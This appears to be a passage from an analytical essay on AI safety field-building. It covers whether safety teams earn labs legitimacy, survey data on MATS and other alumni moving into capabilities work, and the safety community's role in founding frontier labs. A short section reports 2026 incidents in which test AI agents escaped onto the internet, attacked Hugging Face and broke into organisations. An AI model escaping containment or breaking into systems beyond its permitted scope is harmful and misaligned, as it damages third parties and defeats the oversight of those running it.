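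Customers do not seem to have minded. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue at $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. The 2023 and 2025 polls asked different questions, so it is harder to tell how public trust changed. But it had little room to fall, because 82% of voters were already unwilling to trust tech executives to regulate AI.

The second team, Mission Alignment, was smaller. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making sure highly capable AI benefits everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI dissolved the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, where the company said they were doing similar work. Their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", though ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists him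 among the senior people who had left by August.

Sales again kept growing. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, with much of the increase coming after the release of GPT-5.6. A popular new model could easily hide any loss of trust. Few customers had heard of the seven people who were reassigned, so they were unlikely to react anyway. The case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a lab got rid of all its safety staff.

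OpenAI sometimes acts as though looking safe matters little. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. Keeping the word would have been easy. If executives had thought it reassured investors or regulators, they would probably have kept it, unless their lawyers worried about promising something the company might not deliver.

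At other times the company seems to care a good deal. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that strong research leaders in each area reported to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, but they disagreed about whether to call this the end of the team.

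OpenAI was preparing to go public and had just dealt with a serious safety incident, so it had good reason to want a visible safety team. Any company might correct a report it considered false, but the reply suggests that OpenAI expected the loss of the team to look bad, even if the earlier dissolutions had not obviously hurt its sales.

### Whether customers care

In his Stanford article, Malhotra notes some evidence that consumers are sensitive to price and don't care much about corporate responsibility. This counts against the claim, which firms often make, that responsible behaviour wins customers. If the same is true of people who buy AI, safety teams do little for sales, and a lab that wants something in return for them would have to get it from regulators, investors or recruits.

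Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety, but its growth is more simply explained by customers liking its models, particularly for writing software. According to ETV Bharat, its annual revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, far faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause during those same months. If customers had been paying for its caution, one would expect some of them to have hesitated.

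Some business customers care about safety in a narrower sense. A bank wants a chatbot that won't leak account details or invent a refund policy. It may take a well-known safety team as a sign that the product is reliable, in which case the lab benefits commercially from looking safe. But the bank can also test the product, and it has little reason to ask whether the lab could control a far more capable system five years from now.

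Customers who wanted to reward careful companies would also struggle to identify them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues that firms that invest heavily in safety cannot reliably distinguish their products from those of firms that only claim to. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that most of the world's largest companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks, and it argues that those that do gain little credit and may invite criticism.

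This is bad for honest companies, and it weakens the idea that safety work earns much trust. But if outsiders do trust some labs, they will trust careless ones as readily as careful ones.

### Labs with few safety staff

Elon Musk's xAI is the usual example of a lab that has raised money and won contracts with very few safety staff, which suggests that such staff don't give a company a large advantage in the race. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. About a week later the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In January 2026 xAI said it had raised $20 billion even as regulators in several countries were questioning it about sexualised images that Grok had made of real people.

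So a lab can attract government business and enormous amounts of capital without a reputation for safety. But Musk is one of the richest and best-known people in the world, and he owns the network where Grok found its first users. A less famous founder might have needed respectable safety researchers much more. xAI also sells far less AI than OpenAI or Anthropic, which could be due to its reputation but could equally be due to its late start.

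Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, is the opposite case. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, a few months after he founded it and before it had a product. Investors were probably betting on Sutskever, who had helped make some of the most important discoveries in modern AI, though they may have liked the company's emphasis on safety.

There are so few frontier labs, and they differ in so many ways, that comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of safety staff. They do count against the claim that a lab needs a safety team to race. A safety team might still help somewhat, for instance in recruiting engineers, but xAI's fundraising and contracts wouldn't show whether it does.

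### After the agent incidents of 2026

A good reputation should be most useful to a company when something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Further incidents followed in September. These two labs have some of the best-known safety teams in the industry, so if safety staff protect a company from regulators, the effect should have been visible in how regulators responded to these incidents.

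The protection did not stop the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, from investigating AI companies. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, and ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that it concerns unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency sent both companies legal demands for documents two weeks later. Senator Josh Hawley had opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

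The FTC's chairman started the investigation before OpenAI disclosed the attack on another company, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. The labs' reputations had therefore failed to prevent an investigation even before most people knew that anything had gone wrong. This weakens the objection that no reputation would survive such an attack and that the FTC naturally began with the labs whose models had caused the trouble. The investigation might still have begun sooner, or gone further, if the labs had looked less responsible.

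A reputation for safety may even have made matters worse for OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a lab that advertises its caution gives investigators more claims to check than one that doesn't. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency asked for marketing materials as well as records of the incidents. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, possible misleading claims about product safety are among the main subjects of the investigation.

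The FTC also expects to examine the outside evaluator METR, according to NDTV Profit. If it does, at least one regulator is not simply taking outside testing as proof that the labs are safe.

Safety work has not stopped states from suing or regulating AI companies either. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October for allegedly breaking consumer protection laws. That case concerns ChatGPT's effects on young people and on mental health, so it is weak evidence of how states judge the labs' handling of more extreme risks. New York, like California, passed a law on frontier labs in 2025. Both laws came before the incidents, so they can't have been a response to them, but they show that years of hiring safety staff had not persuaded either state not to regulate the labs.

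The White House responded much more gently to the companies, whose agents had spent the summer breaking into other people's computers. On 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, Trump hosted technology executives who signed a voluntary accord on how to police themselves, covering internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. ABC News reports that when Trump was asked whether the accord was binding, he said it was "morally" binding.

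Safety staff probably don't deserve the credit. ABC News notes that Trump had called warnings about the dangers of AI a "HOAX" earlier that month. If he believes that, he didn't need a safety team to persuade him that strict rules are unnecessary. xAI also signed the accord on the same terms as Anthropic. If the administration had been rewarding the labs for their safety work, it would probably have asked more of those that did less.

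The accord could still reduce the demand for binding rules. It is a modest voluntary programme that most leading American companies joined together, close to the arrangement that worked best in the experiments by Malhotra and his colleagues. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, praised it as a set of standards and commitments that "sets forth expectations". Legislators who are satisfied with voluntary commitments may not see the need for a law, though Johnson might have opposed one anyway.

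The public does not yet seem satisfied. CBS News cited a recent poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. A fairer test would put the same questions to people who have and haven't heard of the accord, including congressional staff.

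## How many people trained for safety end up in capabilities work?

Few safety programmes publish how many of their alumni went into capabilities work, although this should be easier to measure than legitimacy because most people list their employers on LinkedIn. The best-known figure comes from a survey in which alumni described their own jobs. Estimates for the programme with the most data range from about 1% to a little over 10%. Much of that gap could come from alumni who didn't answer the survey and from jobs that could count as either safety or capabilities work.

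The MATS programme pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. It had trained 446 people when it advertised its summer 2026 cohort. Fellows receive a $15,000 stipend, free housing and a computing budget. About three-quarters stay on for another six to twelve months. Many do technical research, so they leave with skills that frontier labs pay well for.

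### The 2024 survey

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of those, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if its aims are bad). Another 29% did alignment research independently, so 78% worked on safety. One person (1.4%) worked on capabilities. The leakage ratio, meaning the number of alumni in safety roles for each one in a capabilities role, was 56 to 1.

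MATS originally reported 7%, or five people. It later found that two of the five had not finished the programme in the period the survey covered. Two of the other three had first answered in September 2024, too late for the data behind the statistics. Removing all four left one person in 72. Adding the two late respondents back gives 3 of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers this figure misleading because several other alumni also answered late, and adding only those who went into capabilities work would be unfair. The objection is fair, but the best remedy would have been to add all the late answers.

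Even the corrected figure is less precise than it looks. If 5% of these alumni did capabilities work and the respondents were a random sample, a survey of this size would still include at most one such person about one time in twenty.

The 78% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because more than a third of those people were working independently, which is often precarious. One respondent had spent years applying for safety jobs and found short-term grants too stressful to go back to. Across the whole survey, 39% said job recommendations would help them. Some of the independent researchers have probably found safety jobs since, but those who haven't are among the most likely to take a capabilities job.

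### The people who did not answer

A larger problem is that more than half of the alumni did not reply. A 46% response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni, so the survey missed 85 of them. Someone who has left safety for a well-paid job at a frontier lab has less reason to fill in a safety programme's survey, and may find it awkward. If *r* is the share of the missing 85 who do capabilities work, the share among all the alumni is:

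(1 + 85*r*) ÷ 157

| Share of non-respondents in capabilities work | Share of all alumni in capabilities work |
|---|---|
| 1.4% (same as respondents) | 1.4% |
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 17% |

For the true share to reach 11%, non-respondents would have to be about 14 times as likely as respondents to do capabilities work. That multiple is large, but it is based on only one respondent who reported doing such work. If two more had reported it, the multiple would fall to about five.

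Survey researchers sometimes treat people who answer late as a rough guide to those who never answer. Two of the three eligible alumni who reported capabilities work had answered late, which suggests that 1.4% is too low, though with numbers this small it could easily be a coincidence. MATS does not say how many other alumni answered late. If eight did, then two in ten late respondents were in capabilities work, the same rate as in the table's 20% row.

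### Later figures

When recruiting for its ninth programme, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Leaving out the most recent graduates was sensible, because many would still have been in the programme's extension. In its advertisement for summer 2026, MATS dropped that restriction and said that about 80% of alumni now work directly in the field.

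Both claims come from recruitment posts that don't explain how MATS counted. In 2024, MATS said it was tracing where every alumnus worked, usually from public information, so the 80% may come from that effort. If it does, non-response is less of a problem, but a public profile that lists Anthropic as an employer may not show which team the person is on.

A later figure for capabilities work is much higher than the one from 2024. A comment under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* says that MATS's long-term career data shows eight alumni in safety roles for each one in a capabilities role. The commenter writes of "our alumni" and so apparently works at MATS. The comment gives no headcounts, dates or definitions.

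A ratio of 8 to 1 means that 11% of the people in safety or capabilities roles are in capabilities. The ratio also fits the claim that 80% of alumni work in safety, in which case 10% would work in capabilities and 10% would do something else. Among roughly 450 alumni, about 45 would be in capabilities work.

The match with the 11% in the table doesn't show that one in five non-respondents was doing capabilities work in 2024, because people moving gradually since then would produce the same ratio. The later data presumably covers more programmes, and the early alumni have had more time to change jobs. If 3% of a group moved into capabilities each year and none came back, about 11% would have moved after four years.

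Despite the missing details, 8 to 1 is probably closer to the truth than 56 to 1. Someone who seems to have access to MATS's records volunteered the lower ratio, which makes the programme look worse than the published survey does.

An outside count gives a lower figure for a wider group. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. About 80% still worked in AI safety. In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs but not on their safety teams.

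Clay calls these results directional. He had no formal definition of safety work and judged by eye who was doing it, with some help from AI tools. Two readers were surprised that the share in safety was so high. He could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. The dataset also includes some current participants, and counting them would raise the share in safety.

The 4.5% is not directly comparable with MATS's 8 to 1, partly because several of the nine fellowships train people for policy or journalism, and their alumni are unlikely to be hired to train models. If all 30 people had come from MATS, they would make up about 14% of its profiles, so Clay's count is consistent with a leakage rate of around 10% at MATS. The count also doesn't match capabilities work, because it includes people who do policy or legal work at a frontier lab and leaves out anyone making AI more capable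 at a start-up.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and an unsigned web analysis of the results covers 106 of the 123 people who replied. According to the analysis, the respondents skew heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, so the results should be treated as an upper bound on the programme's impact. The analysis has no category for capabilities work, and its column for frontier labs is hard to believe, with figures of 50% to 100% depending on the cohort. Taken together, the columns imply that at least three-quarters of the respondents belonged to both a safety organisation and a frontier lab. Someone on a lab's safety team might count as both, but the analysis doesn't define either term clearly enough to tell.

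### Who counts as a capabilities worker

All of these ratios depend on how people classify jobs, and the 2024 survey let alumni classify their own. According to MATS, alumni on safety teams at frontier labs generally described their work as alignment or control, but some also ticked the box for capabilities. So a person in the capabilities count may have been doing the safety work MATS trained them to do. The safety count could just as easily include capabilities work, because an engineer who teaches a chatbot to follow instructions could honestly tick only the safety box.

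Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, doubts that anyone can completely separate safety work from capabilities work. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also helped turn raw language models into products that millions of people wanted, which brought more money and talent into the race. Kidd was unsure whether this work had sped up AI unnecessarily, though he thought somebody else would soon have done it.

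His point is reasonable, but the distinction is still useful. Someone who looks for signs of deception in a finished model adds much less to AI capabilities than someone who designs the next training run. The jobs in between are harder to classify, and even a modest number of them can greatly change the ratio of safety to capabilities workers. Suppose that, of 100 alumni, 70 clearly work on safety, 5 clearly work on capabilities, 15 do a mixture and 10 have left AI. Counting the mixed jobs as safety gives a ratio of 17 to 1, while counting them as capabilities gives 3.5 to 1.

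People's work can also change without a change of employer. One MATS respondent was about to join an Anthropic team that deliberately trains models to misbehave so that researchers can study them. The respondent expected to contribute to safety directly, but also looked forward to learning the engineering behind very large models, which would help with the safety research and make it easier to move to a capabilities team later. Managers can also reassign people, as OpenAI did when it dissolved its Mission Alignment team. An alumnus who left a safety team soon after answering a survey would still be counted as a safety worker until the next one.

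A single survey can also overstate leakage, because an alumnus might spend two years at a frontier lab learning to train large models and then take those skills to a safety organisation. Measuring what a programme achieves requires following the same people for years and recording what they work on as well as who employs them.

### Other training programmes

ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches the engineering needed for technical safety research. Participants build a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch and study reinforcement learning, which frontier labs use heavily. ARENA acknowledges that these skills apply to both safety and general AI development, and it selects applicants partly on how likely they are to choose safety.

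On the last day of its summer 2026 course, ARENA asked the 26 participants about their career plans. Six had safety jobs lined up, all from offers they had received before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, eight were applying, five planned to apply later and one was heading for work where AI safety meets biosecurity. Nobody reported plans to go into capabilities work. That is an encouraging sign of motivation, but the participants had just spent weeks surrounded by the safety community, and those who struggle to find a safety job may feel differently a year later.

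BlueDot Impact's introductory courses reach far more people. Its 2022 alignment course, which began at a Cambridge student organisation, accepted 342 people, only 18 of whom already worked on safety. By early 2024, staff had found 123 of the 342 working on safety roughly full-time, based on public profiles and a survey. They didn't report how many of the other 219 worked on capabilities. If one in ten did, there would be fewer than six alumni in safety for each one in capabilities.

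Even so, that would be weaker evidence of harm than the same ratio at MATS. The course was mainly reading and discussion, so anyone who now trains frontier models probably learned how elsewhere. A programme that teaches advanced machine learning is more likely to have given its graduates the skills that got them hired.

There is even less data on other programmes. AI Safety Camp, which organises newcomers into research teams, appears in Clay's dataset mainly as a stepping stone. Nine people moved directly between it and MATS, and seven moved directly between ARENA and MATS. People who attend several programmes appear in several sets of results, so adding the results together would count some successes and some leavers twice.

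Anthropic is a frontier lab that runs its own fellowship, so it would be especially useful to know where its fellows end up. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Training Programs*, a secondary source, puts the share of fellows hired full-time at over 40%. This may be a very good result for safety or a substantial loss of trained people to capabilities work, depending on which teams hired them.

### Movement from capabilities to safety

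People also move from capabilities work to safety. MATS lists Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, among the researchers who frequently advise its fellows. One alumnus in the 2024 survey had left a machine learning engineering job, and thought that staying would have been better for their engineering skills. These are only anecdotes, and none of the programmes above publishes a count of people who made this move.

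The missing count matters because someone who leaves safety for capabilities work may have been heading there anyway. In 2023 MATS argued that most of its fellows would have ended up in AI or machine learning without the programme. The typical fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. Suppose 30 out of 100 such people would have gone into capabilities work without MATS, and 10 do so after it. The programme's observed leakage rate is then 10%, but it has reduced the number of capabilities workers by 20.

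If only five would have gone into capabilities work without MATS, at least five of the same ten leavers went because of the programme. Alumni surveys can't distinguish these cases. One alumnus told MATS that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

BlueDot tried to estimate how its 2022 course affected participants' careers. Of the 105 participants who newly entered safety work after the course, 20 had shown no interest in a safety career when they applied. Staff concluded from these participants' earlier plans and later survey answers that most of them would not have been in safety without the course. The other 85 had already wanted to work in the field, though some said the course had helped them find a role sooner. The estimate covers only people who ended up in safety, so it doesn't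 measure how many people the course sent into capabilities work or kept out of it.

### What MATS does to keep people in safety

The 2023 post also explains how MATS tries to avoid training people for capabilities work. MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, on safety forums and job boards, and through an introductory safety course. Applicants had to know roughly as much as that course taught and answer difficult questions about AI safety. MATS also paid much less than the typical fellow could earn as an intern in industry, though more than a comparable academic position. An applicant who mainly wanted money or a route into AI could do better elsewhere.

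Low pay may help select for people committed to safety. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. But the alumni who responded may not be representative, and someone sincere about safety at 24 can still accept a frontier lab's offer at 28. Low pay may also exclude committed people who have children or debts.

MATS thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five typical capabilities researchers. If the 8 to 1 ratio and the 80% figure are both roughly right, about 45 people from the first eight programmes now work on capabilities, or between five and six per programme, which is more than MATS predicted. Its prediction could still be correct if it was counting only people who would otherwise have stayed out of AI, as it may have been. Later cohorts were also larger than those it had in mind. Even so, these figures give little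 support to the idea that careful selection almost eliminates leakage.

Some of the filters also seem weaker than they were in 2023. By early 2026 MATS was sponsoring The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose audience includes people who build AI products, so it now relies less on channels that mostly reach people already worried about AI. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made around 120 offers. According to the unsigned web analysis, applicants for empirical research described their motivation at the first stage. The score that decided who reached the final stage was then weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills, with no separate mark for motivation. Mentors could still consider motivation in their final choices, but a process that ranks people mostly by technical skill will tend to favour applicants whom frontier labs would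 also like to hire.

No published comparison shows whether any of these measures reduces leakage. MATS may soon be able to compare fellows who came through safety forums with those who came through general advertising, or check whether people's answers about motivation predict where they work three years later. In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, MATS admits that its understanding of its impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". It wants the new analyst to build reliable records of where fellows go and to estimate what each additional fellow is worth. Those records could also show how many of the alumni at frontier labs work on safety, if MATS asks which team they are on and publishes the answer.

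## Did the safety community help to start the companies it worries about?

Critics' most serious complaint about talent leakage is that a handful of people drawn in by the first warnings about AI went on to start the race. Several founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic knew the people who gave those warnings, took their money or shared their fears. Even perfect records of MATS alumni would not include these founders, because MATS began in December 2021, after all three companies had been founded, and none of the founders went through a training programme of that kind.

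### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. That year Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks. DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, a page accompanying an interview with him, lists the talk. The summit was a project of the institute now called MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to take superintelligent AI seriously.

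Yudkowsky also helped DeepMind find its first funding. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits him with helping to connect the company to Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor. According to Business Insider, which cites the New York Times, it was Hassabis who won Thiel over, by talking about chess at a party after spending a year preparing to meet him. Thiel then invested about $2.25 million.

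Legg also spoke candidly about the risks of AI in a 2011 interview with LessWrong, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. But he gave the interview a year after the founding, so it can't show whether his worries led him to start the company.

Some of the other claimed ties are looser. The forum post *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* lists a seed investment in DeepMind by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds safety work. But Tallinn has written that he took no part in the first round, and that his fund joined two later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. The post also lists vaguer kinds of help, such as making AGI a respectable subject, but acknowledges that claims about these easily become speculative.

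Nobody knows whether DeepMind would have found another backer. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about a history of the company, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent AI company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. But they did so after DeepMind had shown investors what AI could do. In 2010 few investors took AGI seriously, and Thiel did so partly because of Yudkowsky. The introduction therefore probably mattered, though it may only have helped DeepMind start sooner or grow faster.

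### OpenAI

Fear of AI was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes how the people most afraid of AI decided they should be the ones to build it. One of them was Elon Musk, who had attended a conference on AI risk earlier in 2015.

Alton recalls in *The end is nigh* that Sam Altman, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start it. Altman knows his own reasons best, but he was writing about a fierce critic of his company and may have enjoyed giving him some of the credit for it.

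Rivalry also played a part. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind and lost it to Google in 2014, and Hagey reports that Altman discussed DeepMind's progress with Thiel. If the safety community helped to create DeepMind, it may also have given OpenAI's founders a company to compete with. But Musk might have resented losing DeepMind to Google, and started a rival lab, even if he had not feared superintelligence.

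Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, the safety community's largest grant to the company. The grant helped a young organisation and signalled that safety-minded donors approved of it, but it came too late to help start OpenAI, which had already been running for more than a year.

### Anthropic

Of the three companies, Anthropic has the closest ties to the safety community. Its founders had worked on safety at OpenAI, and its early investors included Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. Another early investor was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder also gave money to AI safety, which put in $500 million.

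The founders had also done some of the most important capabilities work of the period. Drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, Ellen writes in his essay on Anthropic that Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive, oversaw safety research at OpenAI while co-leading the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei wanted a language model good enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. For GPT-3 he proposed using all 10,000 chips in a new supercomputer at once, when most researchers considered a project with a few dozen chips large. Some colleagues wanted to go more gradually, but Amodei wanted to build the model quickly and hold back its release, giving OpenAI time to make it safe before less careful rivals caught up.

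That time did not materialise. OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and researchers at Google and Meta soon asked their managers for the resources to build their own large language models. Google's and Meta's leaders held back until ChatGPT appeared, but DeepMind put more resources into large language models.

Ellen says his essay is not a balanced analysis, and he acknowledges that people outside the safety community, such as Alec Radford, also drove this work. But he makes a good case that people who cared about safety helped build the models that other companies then set out to match.

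The effect of founding Anthropic is harder to judge. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would probably have kept building larger models there, and the industry would have had one fewer leading competitor. In 2022 Amodei said that Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art without racing ahead. By October 2024 the company was competing on new abilities, and Ellen credits it with releasing the first AI agent that could operate a web browser.

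### A safety method that made chatbots useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety work that is also capabilities work, and Ryan Kidd uses it as his example. Paul Christiano was its main inventor and later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team. Filan (2021) said on a podcast that Christiano went into alignment research straight after his doctorate.

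In the original version, a person watches two short clips of an AI agent and picks the one where it behaves better. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the agent learns to act in ways that model scores highly. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues used the method to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with people judging less than 1% of what the agents did. The method let researchers teach a goal they could recognise but couldn't write down as a formula. OpenAI later used it to make language models follow instructions, and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

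In his January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said he was "50-50" on whether RLHF had done unnecessary harm. He thought somebody else would soon have developed it, and that if ChatGPT had arrived a year or two later, the safety field would have been too small to do much with the extra time. Larger models also made new kinds of safety research possible, including most of the work on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned.

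Kidd's point about the size of the field is persuasive, but it concerns only the research safety workers would have done. Governments would also have had the extra time, though it is unclear whether they would have used it, since few paid much attention to AI until ChatGPT came out.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, stands by his decision to work on RLHF. He argues that training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, and that safety researchers contribute little to overall progress in AI because there are so few of them and most aren't trying to speed it up. A commenter replied that RLHF was probably the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that almost no other lab had set it up in the year and a half between the two releases. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens the commenter's point.

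The critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, at a time when total investment in AI was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion. The person who replied, apparently Christiano, accepted a rise of 2% to 5% but calculated that it would bring AGI forward by only one or two weeks. After allowing for other effects, the same person estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the new money was three to five times as effective as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly towards AGI. That would increase the one or two weeks to between three and ten. The critic's larger worry, which neither estimate includes, was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much more intense.

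These estimates are compatible with Kidd's. Delaying a popular chatbot by a year could have delayed AGI by only weeks, because other research and improvements in chips would have continued.

They also measure the effect of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of that effect. Some commenters thought people were mainly excited by a free chatbot that was easy to use. One defence of Christiano's position was that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have produced something equally good without Christiano. The critic answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have stayed away from the work if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI.

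The critic's best evidence was Bing's chatbot, Sydney, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that the critic doubted it could succeed as a product. The critic treated Sydney as a chatbot made without RLHF, but relied on another forum user's guess about its training. RLHF probably made useful chatbots arrive sooner, though nobody has shown that it did so by years.

### Mechanize

The pattern continued after Anthropic. In April 2025 three former employees of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, launched Mechanize. The company makes simulated work tasks for training and testing AI agents, and says it aims to automate all work. Open Philanthropy had been a major funder of Epoch, so critics complained that money meant to help people prepare for AI had gone toward training the founders of a capabilities company. Some also asked whether Epoch's research had been helping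 the labs all along.

The founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, don't accept that they have done harm. They expect automation to make people far richer, and they are much less worried about catastrophe than most of the safety workforce. They have argued that full automation will come no matter who builds it. Epoch presented itself as a source of evidence about AI and did not require its staff to think AI was dangerous.

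Whether this counts as leakage therefore depends on whether the three ever belonged to the safety workforce. Even if they didn't, a funder has little reason to be reassured, because it paid for the expertise either way, and people who study AI trends closely may conclude that they should build the technology.

### The 2026 argument about field-building

In 2026, a commenter on Bergal's post defending field-building wrote that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all resulted from efforts to draw people into work on extreme risks. The commenter thought field-building had "probably been strongly net negative to date" if the labs count among its results, but wasn't sure that they should.

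Bergal disagreed. She replied that if field-building gets the blame for speeding up the labs, it should also get credit for the wider movement against catastrophic risks, and she thought the world would be worse off without that movement. She doubted that slower progress would have given society much more useful time, and thought people would have faced the same dangers more blindly and with less time to prepare. She also expected any future acceleration from field-building to be much smaller, because so many people with no interest in safety now invest in AI.

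Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the negative verdict was plausible but not obvious. He agreed that anyone who counts the costs so broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. One benefit he gave was the community's long public record of worrying about AI, which people trying to understand the technology can draw on. He thought this might outweigh the harm from the labs' acceleration.

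Counting the movement's benefits as broadly as its costs is fair when judging whether the whole movement should have existed. It helps less when deciding what to fund, because many of the costs and benefits came from separate decisions. Yudkowsky could have written all his warnings without helping DeepMind's founders meet Thiel, and Open Philanthropy could have paid for safety research without giving $30 million to OpenAI. The movement's good work doesn't justify those choices unless it depended on them.

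Some of the harm was harder to avoid. Anyone who warns that AI could become the most powerful technology in history also tells ambitious people that it might be worth building, so even a movement that had never funded a lab would probably have inspired a few founders. Hagey notes that Yudkowsky himself at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence.

### A later start, or the same start with less warning?

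Bergal's second reply depends on what would have happened without the community. The best evidence that the race would have started later is how slowly other companies moved. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but its leaders didn't commit fully to large language models until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese investors also waited for ChatGPT before spending heavily. Ellen guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

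He is probably right that there would have been some delay, but its length is a guess. Google had the researchers, the money and the basic invention, and each new generation of chips made the experiment cheaper. Christiano's defenders point out that Radford developed the training method behind GPT without any connection to alignment, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because he was working at OpenAI, which the safety community may have helped to create.

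Starting three years later would also have delayed progress by less than three years, because developers would have had more powerful chips and could have scaled up faster. Looking back, Christiano thinks this effect was real and outweighed the good that extra safety work would have done during a delay. Ellen objects that the AI boom itself led Nvidia to make more and better chips, so without it there would have been fewer of them. Both effects are plausible, but nobody in the argument offers a measurement of either.

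Without a safety community, the race would therefore most likely have started later, and people would have had less warning. That supports Bergal's claim that people would have faced the dangers more blindly, but it also supports her critic's claim that the community sped up the race. Which matters more depends on how much people would have learned during the delay. Without anyone urging them to prepare, they might have learned very little.

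The community looks worse if we instead compare what happened with a world in which the same people published the same warnings and trained the same researchers, but refused to start or fund frontier labs. Ellen raises a similar idea when he asks why Amodei's colleagues did not respond to GPT-1 by trying to prevent further scaling. In that world the race might have started later. However, the leading labs might have had fewer people who cared about the risks, and safety researchers would have had worse access to the best models. Bergal's reply is a good defence of having a safety community, but a much weaker defence of the community's decisions to back labs.

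Her prediction about the future is more convincing. In 2010 an introduction and $2.25 million could make a large difference to a company trying to build AGI. Today a lab can raise thousands of times as much from people who have never worried about AI risk, so another founder with a safety background would probably change the speed of progress much less. But the growth in funding may also have reduced what one more safety researcher can achieve, so the balance of benefit and harm may not have improved.

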